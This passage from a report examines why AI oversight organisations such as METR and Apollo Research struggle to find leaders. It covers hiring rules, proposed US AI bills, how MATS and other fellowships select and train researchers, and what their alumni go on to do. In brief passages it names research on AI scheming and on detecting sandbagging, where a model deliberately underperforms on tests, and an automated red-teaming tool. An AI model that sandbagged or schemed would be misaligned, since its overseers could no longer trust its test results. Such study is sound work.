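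AISI's technical staff roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, so civil service rules didn't prevent it from hiring. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, credited the new process with letting it compete for people whom employers worldwide wanted. However, the Civil Service Commission was describing its own success, and it did not say how many people AISI hired this way or how long it took. AISI also had a large budget, so it might have grown nearly as fast without the exceptions.

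Hiring by exception, without open competition, makes it easier to favour people the organisation already knows, although the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for the more senior grades. Exceptions used to bring in specialist skills are also for a fixed period. That suits an engineer who wants two years in government, but a research director may need longer to build a team and find out whether its research agenda is sound.

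Rules like these slow hiring in government, but METR and Apollo Research don't have to follow them, so any trouble they have finding leaders must have another cause.

### Do founders and managers have too little status?

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, blamed the field's culture. He argued that researchers often get more respect, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers than people who build organisations, so talented people choose research. He traced this to the academics and technology workers who shaped the early movement and admired lone thinkers more than organisers. He added that people who worry about AI catastrophes tend to be cautious and sceptical, whereas starting an organisation requires a willingness to take risks. He also said that funders had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations.

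He pointed out that many of the field's successful founders, including Beth Barnes of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, work in research-heavy roles. He took this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige over building things. But perhaps people who understand the research are better at running research organisations. He admitted that the post was mostly "hot takes", and as a founder he would gain if founders had more status.

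The replies to *AI safety undervalues founders* were mixed. Several people agreed that the field neglects those who build things. One commenter thought founding an organisation already brought plenty of status, at least once it had some momentum. The commenter argued that founders should usually work in the field first, because they constantly face hard questions with no mentor to ask and little feedback when they get an answer wrong. The commenter also struggled to think of an organisation that had done well without at least one very experienced co-founder. Somebody asked whether Apollo had one when it started. Apollo has done well, although its co-founder Hobbhahn was not senior when it began, having done doctoral research in machine learning and a MATS fellowship.

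Critics also worried about weak feedback, because a bad AI safety charity can survive as long as its funders like it, whereas a bad company usually runs out of customers. They therefore wanted founders who could judge for themselves whether the work was useful. One critic contrasted people who set out to build an army of researchers with "reluctant founders", who see work that needs doing, can't do it all themselves and so build a team. Kidd accepted that founders of research organisations should often lead research papers too, but thought pairing a good researcher with a good operator could also work.

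A commenter who had helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 said that the participant whom the workshops most obviously influenced went on to work at OpenAI on making models more capable. People who influence many careers can do a lot of good or harm, and often can't tell which at the time.

The reply most relevant to oversight organisations was that nobody needs to start a fifth evaluations company when people who want to do that work can join METR. New organisations also need leaders, and if a senior researcher leaves METR to found a rival, METR loses one of the few people who can supervise its staff. More founders would ease the shortage of leaders only if many of them came from outside the field, or if founding an organisation taught people to lead sooner than they would have learned otherwise.

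*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* contains a narrower and more plausible version of Kidd's argument. In most companies and political parties, people compete for the top jobs because these bring more money and status. The head of an AI safety organisation often gets little more of either than a technical researcher, and carries more risk and responsibility. This might well deter researchers, whom the field mostly trains, though it wouldn't deter an operations manager, for whom leading is still a promotion. An oversight organisation could test the idea fairly cheaply by offering its next research director much more than its senior researchers earn and seeing whether any of them applied.

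### Hiring people the employer already knows

Employers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. They gave these more weight than qualifications, interviews or even publications. They said they had too little time for supervision to risk mistakes.

A rough example shows why this is sensible for each employer. Suppose 300 people apply for a job that five of them could do well. A good test passes four of those five and wrongly passes one in twenty of the others, leaving the employer with about 19 people, of whom four could do the job well. Someone a trusted colleague has watched for three months may easily be a safer choice than a random one of the 19, even if the best of the 19 would have been better.

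When every employer hires through personal contacts, able people without contacts in the field stay outside it, and employers conclude that there are hardly any able people. This probably affects senior outsiders most, because someone who has managed scientists for 15 years in another field has excellent references, but from people nobody in AI safety knows. Anyone hired through contacts also leaves a gap at another organisation in the same small circle.

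The number of such people is disputed. The May 2026 reviewer wrote that there were almost no pools of outside candidates with experience of building a field. When one reader questioned this, she explained that such people existed but were hard to find because they shared no job title or professional community. Another reader still found the claim astonishing, pointing to the environmental movement, whose Sierra Club has chapters in every American state and some four million members, and suggested that employers might not be looking in the right places. Both sides may be right, in which case more recruiting effort would ease part of the shortage.

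Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates as a three-month project but would produce less research. Trials would suit junior applicants better than senior ones, because a laboratory head with a mortgage is unlikely to leave a job for a month's trial.

### How new laws could raise demand

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills to regulate the most advanced AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced models. Under the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations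 instead. An earlier House draft described in *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* (2026) would have required licensed verification organisations to audit the largest developers twice a year.

Two recent arrangements give a rough idea of how many people oversight would need. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI uses six evaluators, and Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal tools. If a law covered eight companies and each needed six evaluators, the total would be 48, nearly five times the estimated full-time staff of the American centre in 2025. If each manager led five to ten researchers, these evaluators would need five to ten managers, as well as senior researchers to judge the evidence. Testing every important model before internal use would probably take more people than a pilot does.

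None of the bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. That is enough time to recruit experienced people from other fields and teach them about AI safety, but not to turn many of today's fellows into senior researchers. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous work, and so might have to decide, before most of the evaluators had arrived, whether the evidence justified using them.

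The bills would also face different obstacles. Government evaluators would be subject to federal hiring rules and to the kind of politics that seems to have led to Burns losing his job. Independent organisations could hire faster and perhaps pay more, but they would depend on the companies' cooperation and compete with one another for the few senior people available.

Some of the extra demand may come much sooner. Hashim and colleagues also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Four weeks is too little time to train an experienced evaluator. Companies without an auditor will therefore have to approach the existing oversight organisations, which are already busy, or large consulting firms, which have plenty of managers but may have few people who can tell whether a safety test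 measured the right thing.

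## How MATS and similar fellowships select and train researchers

Many future leaders of oversight organisations will probably pass through a fellowship, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo did. How ready they are to lead will depend partly on what they practise there.

MATS now runs three cohorts a year. It advertised the next one as 12 weeks of research, mainly in Berkeley and London, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows will get housing, meals, travel and $6,400 a month, up from the $5,000 a month offered for the ten-week autumn cohort that ended on 4 December. They can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing for technical work, or $8,000 for other work. They choose from seven tracks: empirical research (experiments on AI models), theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building.

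### From application to offer

An applicant for the autumn 2026 cohort described the whole process in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The applicant had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science and written papers on automated planning and mathematics, but had no machine-learning experience to put on a CV.

The first stage took about two hours and required a CV, two essays and the names of referees. For winter 2027, MATS also set a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. A week later the applicant reached the second stage, and then had about a week to take two tests and apply to individual streams. A stream is a group of fellows who work on one research agenda under one or more mentors. In the first test, the applicant wrote code to check an AI model's answers and scored 435 out of 600, apparently a low mark. In the second, the research-taste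 test, the applicant had to propose hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and decide which to follow up first.

The applicant spent 20 to 25 hours writing roughly 4,500 words for nine streams. After several weeks of silence, OpenAI's safety team offered a 25-minute interview, in which the applicant presented a paper received the day before and discussed research ideas. Only OpenAI's stream accepted the applicant. The whole process took 35 to 40 hours, and the applicant thought 24 would have been enough with fewer streams.

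MATS makes the final match from two sets of rankings, the mentors' ranking of applicants and the applicants' ranking of streams.

Many of the stream essays ask for a research idea, so they test research taste. The applicant suspected that one of these essays was the main reason for the interview. But a good proposal doesn't show whether its author would drop the project after a bad first experiment. Little in the process besides the references shows how an applicant treats colleagues.

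Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, selects his fellows separately. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 people would join a five-week online programme, and some of them would then continue to the full fellowship. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he wrote that his ideal application teaches him something new by testing a hypothesis and presenting the evidence for and against it. A mentor should learn much more from watching people work for five weeks than from an interview. But the programme also takes more than a month of every participant's time, even if they don't get into the full fellowship.

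### How MATS chooses mentors

MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they ask other researchers to judge potential mentors. MATS called its method for the winter 2024–25 cohort a "chain of trust". Staff chose advisers, advisers helped choose mentors, mentors chose fellows, and fellows often chose their own projects.

That winter 87 people applied to be mentors. They wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and funders rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly those in their own areas of research, and the typical applicant was rated by four advisers. MATS generally accepted people who averaged at least 7, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. It ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows. Interpretability researchers were 28% of the applicants but only 18%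 of the mentors, while people who work on evaluations were 16% of the applicants and 21% of the mentors. This shift probably helped oversight organisations a little.

The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should have. For returning mentors, MATS considered ratings from its research managers and earlier fellows. This is one of the few systematic checks in the field on whether senior researchers supervise well.

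One reader complained that statistics about the advisers' fields gave outsiders almost no way to judge whether to trust the advisers. MATS later named ten of the twelve, including Hobbhahn, Nanda and Ethan Perez, who have all also been MATS mentors. MATS ignored any ratings advisers gave themselves. Still, a small group of established researchers strongly influences what newcomers work on, so Christian Szegedy's worry about mentors' blind spots also applies to how mentors are chosen.

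Mentors also get some training from the programme. MATS found that mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort thought their mentoring had improved by 18% on average, though people tend to rate themselves generously. The field's greatest shortage seems to be of senior researchers who can supervise, so MATS may add as much to the supply of leaders by giving mentors practice as by training fellows.

### Selection in summer 2026

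*MATS fellow selection* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on selection. It appears on the same unsigned website, probably MATS's own, as the analysis of the research-taste test. It reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the final stage, about 120 got offers and about 63 others went on a waiting list.

These figures mostly fit what MATS has published under its own name. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows with 100 mentors. An intake of 120 from 2,200 applicants is about 5.5%, within the 4% to 7% that MATS tells applicants it selects. The figure of 600 is less reliable. Elsewhere, the unsigned website counts 791 people at the final stage in the empirical track alone, partly because MATS let some applicants reach that stage by other routes.

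An AI model did much of the early marking, although MATS generally bans applicants from using one to write their answers. It screened out people who clearly fell short and graded the rest against written criteria. MATS then combined the marks for the empirical track into one score:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The real marks run from 0 to 4, but this example uses a scale of 0 to 100 to make it easier to follow. A candidate with 90 for research skills, 90 for technical execution and 40 for soft skills scores 45 + 31.5 + 6 = 82.5. A candidate with 70, 70 and 100 scores 35 + 24.5 + 15 = 74.5. The stronger communicator scores eight points lower, although an organisation looking for an Amplifier might well prefer that person.

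MATS also reduced the research mark of applicants whose experience was less relevant to the streams they wanted, multiplying it by 0.85 for an adjacent field and by 0.60 for a distant one. If the first applicant in the example had done research only in a distant field, their research mark would fall from 90 to 54 and their total to 64.5, well below the second applicant's score. A distant background can lower the total by up to 20 points, which is more than the 15 available for soft skills. The reduction is reasonable for a programme that needs results in 12 weeks, but it disadvantages experienced scientists from other fields, who could probably become supervisors much sooner than new graduates could.

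MATS chose the weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would best have predicted the mentors' choices. The weight on research skills rose to 0.57, the weight on soft skills fell to 0.05, and machine-learning engineering, which is half of the technical mark, got no weight. The new weights predicted the choices only slightly better than the old ones, so MATS had little reason to change its formula. They do suggest that mentors gave soft skills even less weight than the formula did.

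*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors' preferences varied by stream. Mentors in streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems valued soft skills as well as software engineering. But in streams that evaluate what AI systems can do, applicants with better soft skills were less likely to be on a mentor's list after the analyst adjusted for their other marks. The samples were small, and mentors who need experiments finished in 12 weeks have good reason to look for other qualities. However, evaluation is the core work of an oversight organisation, and its head will spend a lot of time negotiating with companies.

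The score predicted mentors' choices reasonably well. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that 29% of the top fifth of empirical applicants by score made at least one stream's list, compared with 2% of the bottom three-fifths. Much of this gap arose because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the mentors. Among those who did, a listed applicant outscored an unlisted one about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

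The score also missed some good people. Fourteen of Nanda's trainees had failed MATS's second stage, yet eight of them made a list, mostly through his separate process. Perhaps observing them for longer revealed ability that their applications hadn't shown, but they had also had extra training and more time to impress him.

### What predicted mentors' ratings

An applicant whom mentors want can later disappoint them, so the more important test is how well applications predict the ratings mentors give afterwards. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* examined this for three cohorts before summer 2026. All the application features together explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the first cohort, 34% in the second and 26% in the third.

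Even these modest figures are probably too high. The analysis covered only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort and used at least seven features for the second and third cohorts. In groups that small, seven features unrelated to performance would still explain about a tenth of the variation by chance.

No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Reviewers' marks for research independence looked useful in the two cohorts that had them. The website's overview calls publication record the most consistent signal and recommends that reviewers keep considering it.

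The clearest negative result was for CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that people who did well on the test were much more likely to get into MATS, but that fellows' scores were almost unrelated to their mentors' ratings. The overview therefore recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

MATS should be careful about acting on this, because most of the people it admitted could code well. Differences between good coders may matter little even if a bad coder would have struggled. To find out whether bad coders struggle, MATS would have to admit some people with low coding scores and see how they did. Every other feature has the same problem to some degree, because no mentor rated the applicants MATS turned away.

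The type of referee a fellow had helped a little in predicting mentors' ratings. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in one cohort of 86 fellows, the 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. The 40 with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. But having a referee from an AI safety organisation did not improve the prediction once the analyst accounted for reviewers' marks. Mentors may also think more highly of fellows recommended by people the mentors know.

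Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts, even though MATS partly centralised its selection for the last of them. The analyst took this as a sign that the quality of the applicants matters more than how they are chosen. It could also mean that mentors judge fellows mostly against one another, so the average would hardly change whatever MATS did. Mentors didn't rate fellows on managing people, so MATS could not identify who could run an organisation even if it predicted these ratings perfectly.

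### The 12 weeks

*MATS 9 retrospective and advice* is a fellow's account of working in Berkeley from January to March 2026 under Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The fellow's team spent about five of the 12 weeks running small experiments to find a project worth doing. The fellow thought this was unusual, and that most teams looked at one or two ideas for no more than two weeks.

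How much choice fellows have over their research depends on the stream. In Anthropic's stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. In another stream, which builds tests of AI's ability to defend computer systems, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. Turner and Cloud's fellows practise choosing and abandoning research directions. Fellows who start with an assigned direction mostly practise designing experiments, which is valuable but less like a leader's job.

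MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Turner and Cloud's team met every Thursday, and one fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present their latest experiments and plan the next ones. Sometimes they discovered that they had spent a whole day on something that could never have worked. Regular criticism is good training in weighing evidence. But fellows rarely have to make hard decisions alone, because they can ask their mentor. In Anthropic's stream, the primary mentor is the main decision-maker at important points in the project.

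Research managers also meet most fellows weekly. The Berkeley fellow found them surprisingly helpful and compared them to life coaches who specialise in research. In the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor also reported getting 10% more done because of research management and valued it at $3,000. Fellows see how a good manager works, which may be useful later, but they don't manage anyone themselves.

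Fellows do, however, have AI agents to supervise. The Berkeley fellow used Anthropic's model Claude for all coding and tried to run four serious experiments at once. All four had critical flaws because the fellow couldn't keep track of them well enough, and the fellow then set a limit of two. Claude also made basic scientific mistakes. For example, when the fellow wanted other agents to review a dataset without knowing what behaviour it contained, Claude often gave them a file with the behaviour in its name. Catching such errors is good practice for reviewing a team's results, but it doesn't prepare fellows to tell a colleague that their work isn't good enough.

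Living and eating with other researchers also helps. The fellow learned from casual conversation that others were already working on two promising ideas, and so avoided duplicating their work. Someone who later runs an organisation will need contacts like these for the same reason, and to recruit staff.

Around the middle of the programme, fellows usually submit a research plan. Of all the stages, this comes closest to setting a research agenda, because fellows must explain which risk they want to reduce and how their project would help. But in the cohorts that the unsigned website covers, the marks for these plans were only weakly related to mentors' ratings, and the relationship weakened over time. Perhaps mentors care more about results than plans, or perhaps reviewers from outside a project find it hard to judge. A plan for one person's research also involves few of the decisions about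 staff and money that a team's agenda requires.

At the end of the fellowship, fellows present a poster at a symposium for people in AI safety, where they have to explain their work to researchers who know nothing about it and answer questions. The head of an oversight organisation needs to do this too, but often to a tougher audience, such as a company that wants a finding removed.

### Six to twelve more months

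About two weeks later, many fellows begin the extension phase, which lasts 6 to 12 months. MATS awards places based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two pieces of work (MATS, 2026). Winter 2027 fellows who continue will receive a stipend of $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 for a full year. They will also get continued mentorship and money for computing, and can work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere.

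Most fellows stay at MATS for an extension after the first three months. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 fellows in one cohort did so, and MATS now accepts more than 80% of those who apply to extend. The extension accounts for about 60% of all the time that fellows spend at MATS.

MATS expects fellows to work much more independently during the extension. A fellow who picks a poor direction in March may still be dealing with the consequences in September. This is unpleasant, but it is probably the best training in research taste that the programme offers. The extension also gives fellows time to look for jobs. The Berkeley fellow advised newcomers not to apply for jobs during the first 12 weeks, because a strong reference from a mentor was worth more. The same fellow reported that MATS was happy for people to leave the extension early for full-time work.

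The extension leaves out much the same things as the main programme. MATS still provides the money and the mentor, and the fellow is still responsible mainly for their own research. A fellow could finish 15 months at MATS as an excellent independent researcher without having hired anyone or reviewed a subordinate's work.

### Other fellowships

With its extension, MATS is longer than most of the comparable British programmes, but Astra has a longer main phase. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra and describes its terms in *Astra Fellowship* and *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The table gives terms for early 2027 for LASR Labs and ERA, and for early 2026 for Pivotal. Pivotal's terms come from a careers notice, Harvard FAS's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow*.

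| Programme | Length and main location | Pay | Supervision | Intended participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, then 6–12 months for most fellows | $6,400 a month, plus housing | Mentor for at least an hour a week; research manager | People with research potential, including some new to machine learning |
| Astra | 5 months in Berkeley | $8,400 a month | Weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager | People who want a full-time job in AI safety or to start an organisation |
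| LASR Labs | 13 weeks in London | £15,000 in total | One supervisor for a team of three or four | People who want to join a technical safety team within a year |
| ERA | 10 weeks in Cambridge | £10,000 in total, plus lodging | Mentor for an hour a week; research manager | Researchers and entrepreneurs at any career stage |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks in London | £6,000–£8,000 in total | Mentor and research management | Mostly early-career researchers |

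LASR pays about £5,000 a month, ERA about £4,300 and Pivotal between £2,900 and £3,900. That is good money for a recent student, but a senior engineer or laboratory head would usually have to take a large pay cut. Fellowships that are formally open to everyone will therefore still attract mostly young people.

LASR trains some skills that MATS may not. Participants spend their first week comparing a handful of possible projects, because LASR considers choosing a question to be a research decision in itself. They then write a paper as a team, so they have to divide up the work and settle disagreements. However, a joint paper doesn't show employers who had the good ideas.

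Astra's strategy and governance stream is for people who can handle difficult, poorly defined problems. Constellation also gives fellows who want to start organisations advice on hiring, fundraising and running a business. This is more relevant to leading an oversight organisation than anything in the usual research fellowship, though advice alone doesn't give fellows experience of hiring. ERA offers its best fellows funded full-time positions for six months or more, which have some of the same benefits as MATS's extension. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* also says that mentors can introduce fellows to collaborators and advise them on where and when to publish.

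The Anthropic Fellows Program is unusual because an AI company runs it. The next round starts in January 2027 and lasts about four months, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Applicants need to program well in Python but don't need a doctorate, publications or machine-learning experience. They can choose between AI safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Former fellows could be valuable to an oversight organisation because they have seen how a leading company works, but Anthropic gets to know them first and can pay them more.

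MATS recommends SPAR and ARENA to applicants who want to improve their chances. Of the two, only SPAR lets them practise research under a mentor. GovAI's fellowships are for people who study AI governance.

### What employers would change

Some employers complained to MATS Research that three months was often too short to identify independent researchers. They proposed several remedies, the most obvious being to watch candidates for longer in realistic conditions before hiring them.

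In the earlier rough calculation about research taste, one success left an observer 67% confident. A fellow who stayed at MATS for a 12-month extension could complete five three-month projects. On the same assumptions, three successes out of five would raise an employer's confidence to 78%, and four would raise it to 91%. Employers who looked only at results would still make quite a few mistakes. They would learn more by asking the mentor how the fellow chose the projects and what happened when one failed.

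Some employers wanted four-week work trials, which would give them less time to observe candidates. A trial could show whether somebody fits into a particular team, but it would show even less than a fellowship about whether they can work alone. An employer could use both approaches, with short trials for junior posts and long observation for people who might lead.

Another proposal was for mentors to write standard assessments of their fellows. Employers learn little from ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Given the halo effect in MATS's ratings, a few specific questions might work better than separate marks. Mentors could say, for example, which project the fellow abandoned and whether they had to suggest abandoning it.

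Employers also wanted technical fellows to work on large shared codebases, where they would have to understand other people's code and coordinate changes. This would mainly help future engineers, though learning to coordinate with colleagues is useful for anyone who later runs a team.

Employers recommended that governance fellows take placements in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks. They thought people learn how institutions really work by being inside them, and that a placement is far more valuable than a policy paper written alone. Technical fellows who hope to lead an oversight organisation might benefit just as much, because they will have to bargain with companies and officials, and research fellowships teach them very little about how to do that.

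The last suggestion was to teach fellows more about the field as a whole, including forecasting, the economics of computing and which threats are plausible. This would help a future leader decide which risks to test for, but it would take time from research. A fellow with only 12 weeks and no publications may reasonably prefer to work on a paper.

None of these proposals would give fellows experience of supervising other people. MATS could try that fairly easily. It now runs three cohorts a year, so a fellow on a 12-month extension will usually still be there when several new groups arrive. Some of these fellows could each help to supervise one newcomer, while the mentor checked the fellow's advice and a research manager asked the newcomer how it was going. Some of the newcomer's guidance would come from a less experienced supervisor, and the fellow would lose a few hours of research each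 week. But the fellow's future employers could then ask how the newcomer had done.

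## What fellowship alumni go on to do

MATS told applicants for its winter 2026 programme that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. MATS compiled these figures itself and did not say how many alumni they covered, how it found out what the alumni were doing, or what counted as working on AI safety.

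MATS's first four programmes had about 157 alumni, 63 more fellows took part in winter 2023–24, and records of alumni publications list 75 from summer 2024. That makes roughly 300 people, so the 10% would be about 30 founders, some of whom probably co-founded the same start-up. MATS also wrote that more than 200 of these alumni were at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo. This is consistent with a total of 300, but it combines people who work for AI companies with people who check those companies' claims.

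MATS has changed which alumni the figures describe. When advertising its summer 2026 programme, it applied them to alumni in general, but for autumn 2026 it went back to alumni from before 2025. On its website, MATS now gives a figure of 75% of alumni and says that 631 people have taken part since late 2021. The figure may be lower only because recent fellows are still looking for work, but MATS doesn't explain the change.

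### Earlier surveys of MATS alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78% is close to the later claim of 80%.

Including the roughly 85 people who didn't reply could change this figure a lot. If all of them had left the field, the share of alumni still in it would be 36%, and if none had, it would be 90%. The true share is probably somewhere in the middle, since people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about AI safety.

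The categories were also somewhat unreliable. MATS later listed three alumni who had said they were working on making AI more capable. Two were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and one of them called the work "alignment and pretraining". The third was helping start-ups that aimed to make AI safer.

Results from a smaller group were less encouraging. MATS contacted the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Of those, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety work and three (17%) had no job. With so few replies, one more person without a job would have raised the last figure to 22%.

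MATS reported that of the 18 former fellows working full-time on AI safety, a third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate, and 6%, or one person, worked at a technical safety organisation. Elsewhere in the same report, however, it wrote that about 17% had found work at established organisations. Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded. It blamed unemployment among former fellows partly on its own failure to prepare them for leaving, and planned to offer more career coaching.

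The mentors of the same cohort had been more optimistic. MATS reported that, at the end of the main programme, they thought 41% of the fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI safety team and 16% could found a safety organisation within a year. Of the 18 people who replied after the extension, one had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research. The comparison is a little unfair to the mentors, because they were judging what fellows could do, and fellows who found a job straight away had less reason to join the extension. Still, it suggests that mentors' opinions are a poor substitute for tracking what fellows go on to do.

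### Outcomes at other fellowships

The broadest outside count is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* Clay collected profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and estimated that around 80% were working in AI safety. About 30 others worked at leading AI companies, outside the safety teams. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and warned that the result was only a rough indication.

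Clay's figure is probably too high as a measure of careers. Clay found these people through LinkedIn, and somebody who has left the field may not list a fellowship there. Some were still doing their fellowships, and 72 people, or 11%, had gone on to another one, which keeps them in the field but isn't a permanent job. At ERA, 17 out of 84 had done so, and at MATS, 15 out of 218. A second fellowship may be sensible for someone who needs six months to change careers, but it uses another mentor's time.

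Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs stated in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but had published no report to support this. The Talos Fellowship, which places people in policy jobs, gave its numbers, 58 out of 83 alumni, but only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact claimed that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term.

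ERA has supported more than 200 fellows but gives no employment rate. Its *Alumni outcomes* page lists 27 alumni and their employers. Three are at the British institute, one is at Apollo, and one is at the American centre, which the page lists under its former name. The page doesn't give job titles, so it is unclear whether any of them lead a team. It is also partly out of date, since it lists one woman at GovAI but describes her earlier on the page as working at Microsoft.

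### Alumni who lead oversight organisations

An 80% employment rate doesn't show how many alumni became leaders. Based on the evidence MATS has published, only two of its alumni clearly lead an oversight organisation or a team in one: Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo Research and Joseph Bloom at the British institute.

Hobbhahn joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23 with far more experience than a typical beginner, from his doctoral research and some independent work on alignment. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, mentored him, and Hobbhahn published several pieces on the inner workings of neural networks.

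Apollo opened in 2023, less than a year after Hobbhahn started the fellowship. He has written that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", mainly because the programme let him get to know potential co-founders, and much less because of its training. Founders have to know and trust one another, and it is hard to find people who share a research agenda and are also pleasant to work with. At MATS he could get to know others and see what they were working on and how it was going before anyone had to commit to anything.

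This is only one founder's opinion, and Hobbhahn has since become a mentor and adviser at MATS. But founders don't usually have much reason to credit a training programme for their company, and his explanation is specific enough to be believable. Without MATS, he might well have led something else, but he probably would not have had that particular group of colleagues at a time when few organisations were testing AI systems for scheming.

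Bloom took part in the winter of 2023–24 with Neel Nanda as his mentor. He is now Head of Model Transparency at the British institute, where his team studies whether people can monitor AI systems and understand their reasoning well enough to keep control of them. One of the team's recent projects tested ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. MATS doesn't say when he got the job, but it must have been within about two and a half years of his taking part.

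Bloom's background is in computational biology and statistics. Before his current job he maintained one widely used software package for studying the internals of language models and wrote another. He also supervised research as a mentor at LASR Labs, which gave him some practice in guiding other people's work. Fellows rarely get that practice during the fellowship.

A third case depends on what counts as an oversight organisation. After MATS, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi tested GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for METR. He then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built a tool that automatically searches for ways to make AI models misbehave. He has since left to found another start-up, WeaveMind, so he is at most a former leader of an oversight organisation.

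Two leaders among about 300 alumni from before 2025 is less than 1%, but this is a minimum. MATS's website profiles only a small selection of alumni, and others may lead teams at METR, Apollo or the British institute without appearing there. A proper count would require matching lists of alumni against lists of staff and their job titles, which MATS could probably do in a few days.

The two cases also don't show that a beginner can learn to lead in a year or two. Both men arrived with research or technical experience, and Hobbhahn became the head of an organisation by founding it, so no employer had to decide whether he was ready. Alumni who became supervisors at AI companies may be more typical. Nina Panickssery, for example, took part in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several groups of fellows. The field has gained a supervisor, but she doesn't work in oversight.

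### Other organisations alumni founded

Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. He was also one of Hubinger's fellows in the winter of 2022–23, so at least two of the best-known alumni organisations came from the same mentor's stream in the same few months. Hubinger may be unusually good at choosing or encouraging founders, or that group may have been lucky. Either way, it would be risky to assume that 10% of every cohort will become founders.

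MATS's announcements name seven alumni start-ups: Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex, Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. In a reply to comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd listed 16 organisations that he considers central examples of success in AI safety. Apollo is the only one on both lists. Several of the others on Kidd's list are older than MATS, so they could hardly have come from it. Still, MATS's figure of 10% includes active organisations that have not yet had much influence as well as those that have.

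Alumni who found an organisation are not always still leading one a few years later. Thomas Larsen attended MATS twice, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. This isn't necessarily a failure, since he may be more useful as a researcher.

The early record may be a poor guide to later cohorts too. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd thinks fellows' technical ability has risen consistently. One critic replied that the typical fellow had become worse, and that by the end of a programme half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected this but accepted that the proportion of strong Connectors seemed to have fallen as mentors looked more for people who could run experiments. He thought the total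 number of strong Connectors had generally risen because the programme had grown. If he is right, MATS may still produce as many potential heads of oversight organisations as before, but they will be a smaller share of each cohort.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Even a perfect count of alumni would not show how much MATS had helped them, because the programme is so selective that many of them would probably have had good careers without it. Kidd told Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, that alumni who founded organisations were "overdetermined to be great researchers". He thought references from leading researchers had also helped them succeed.

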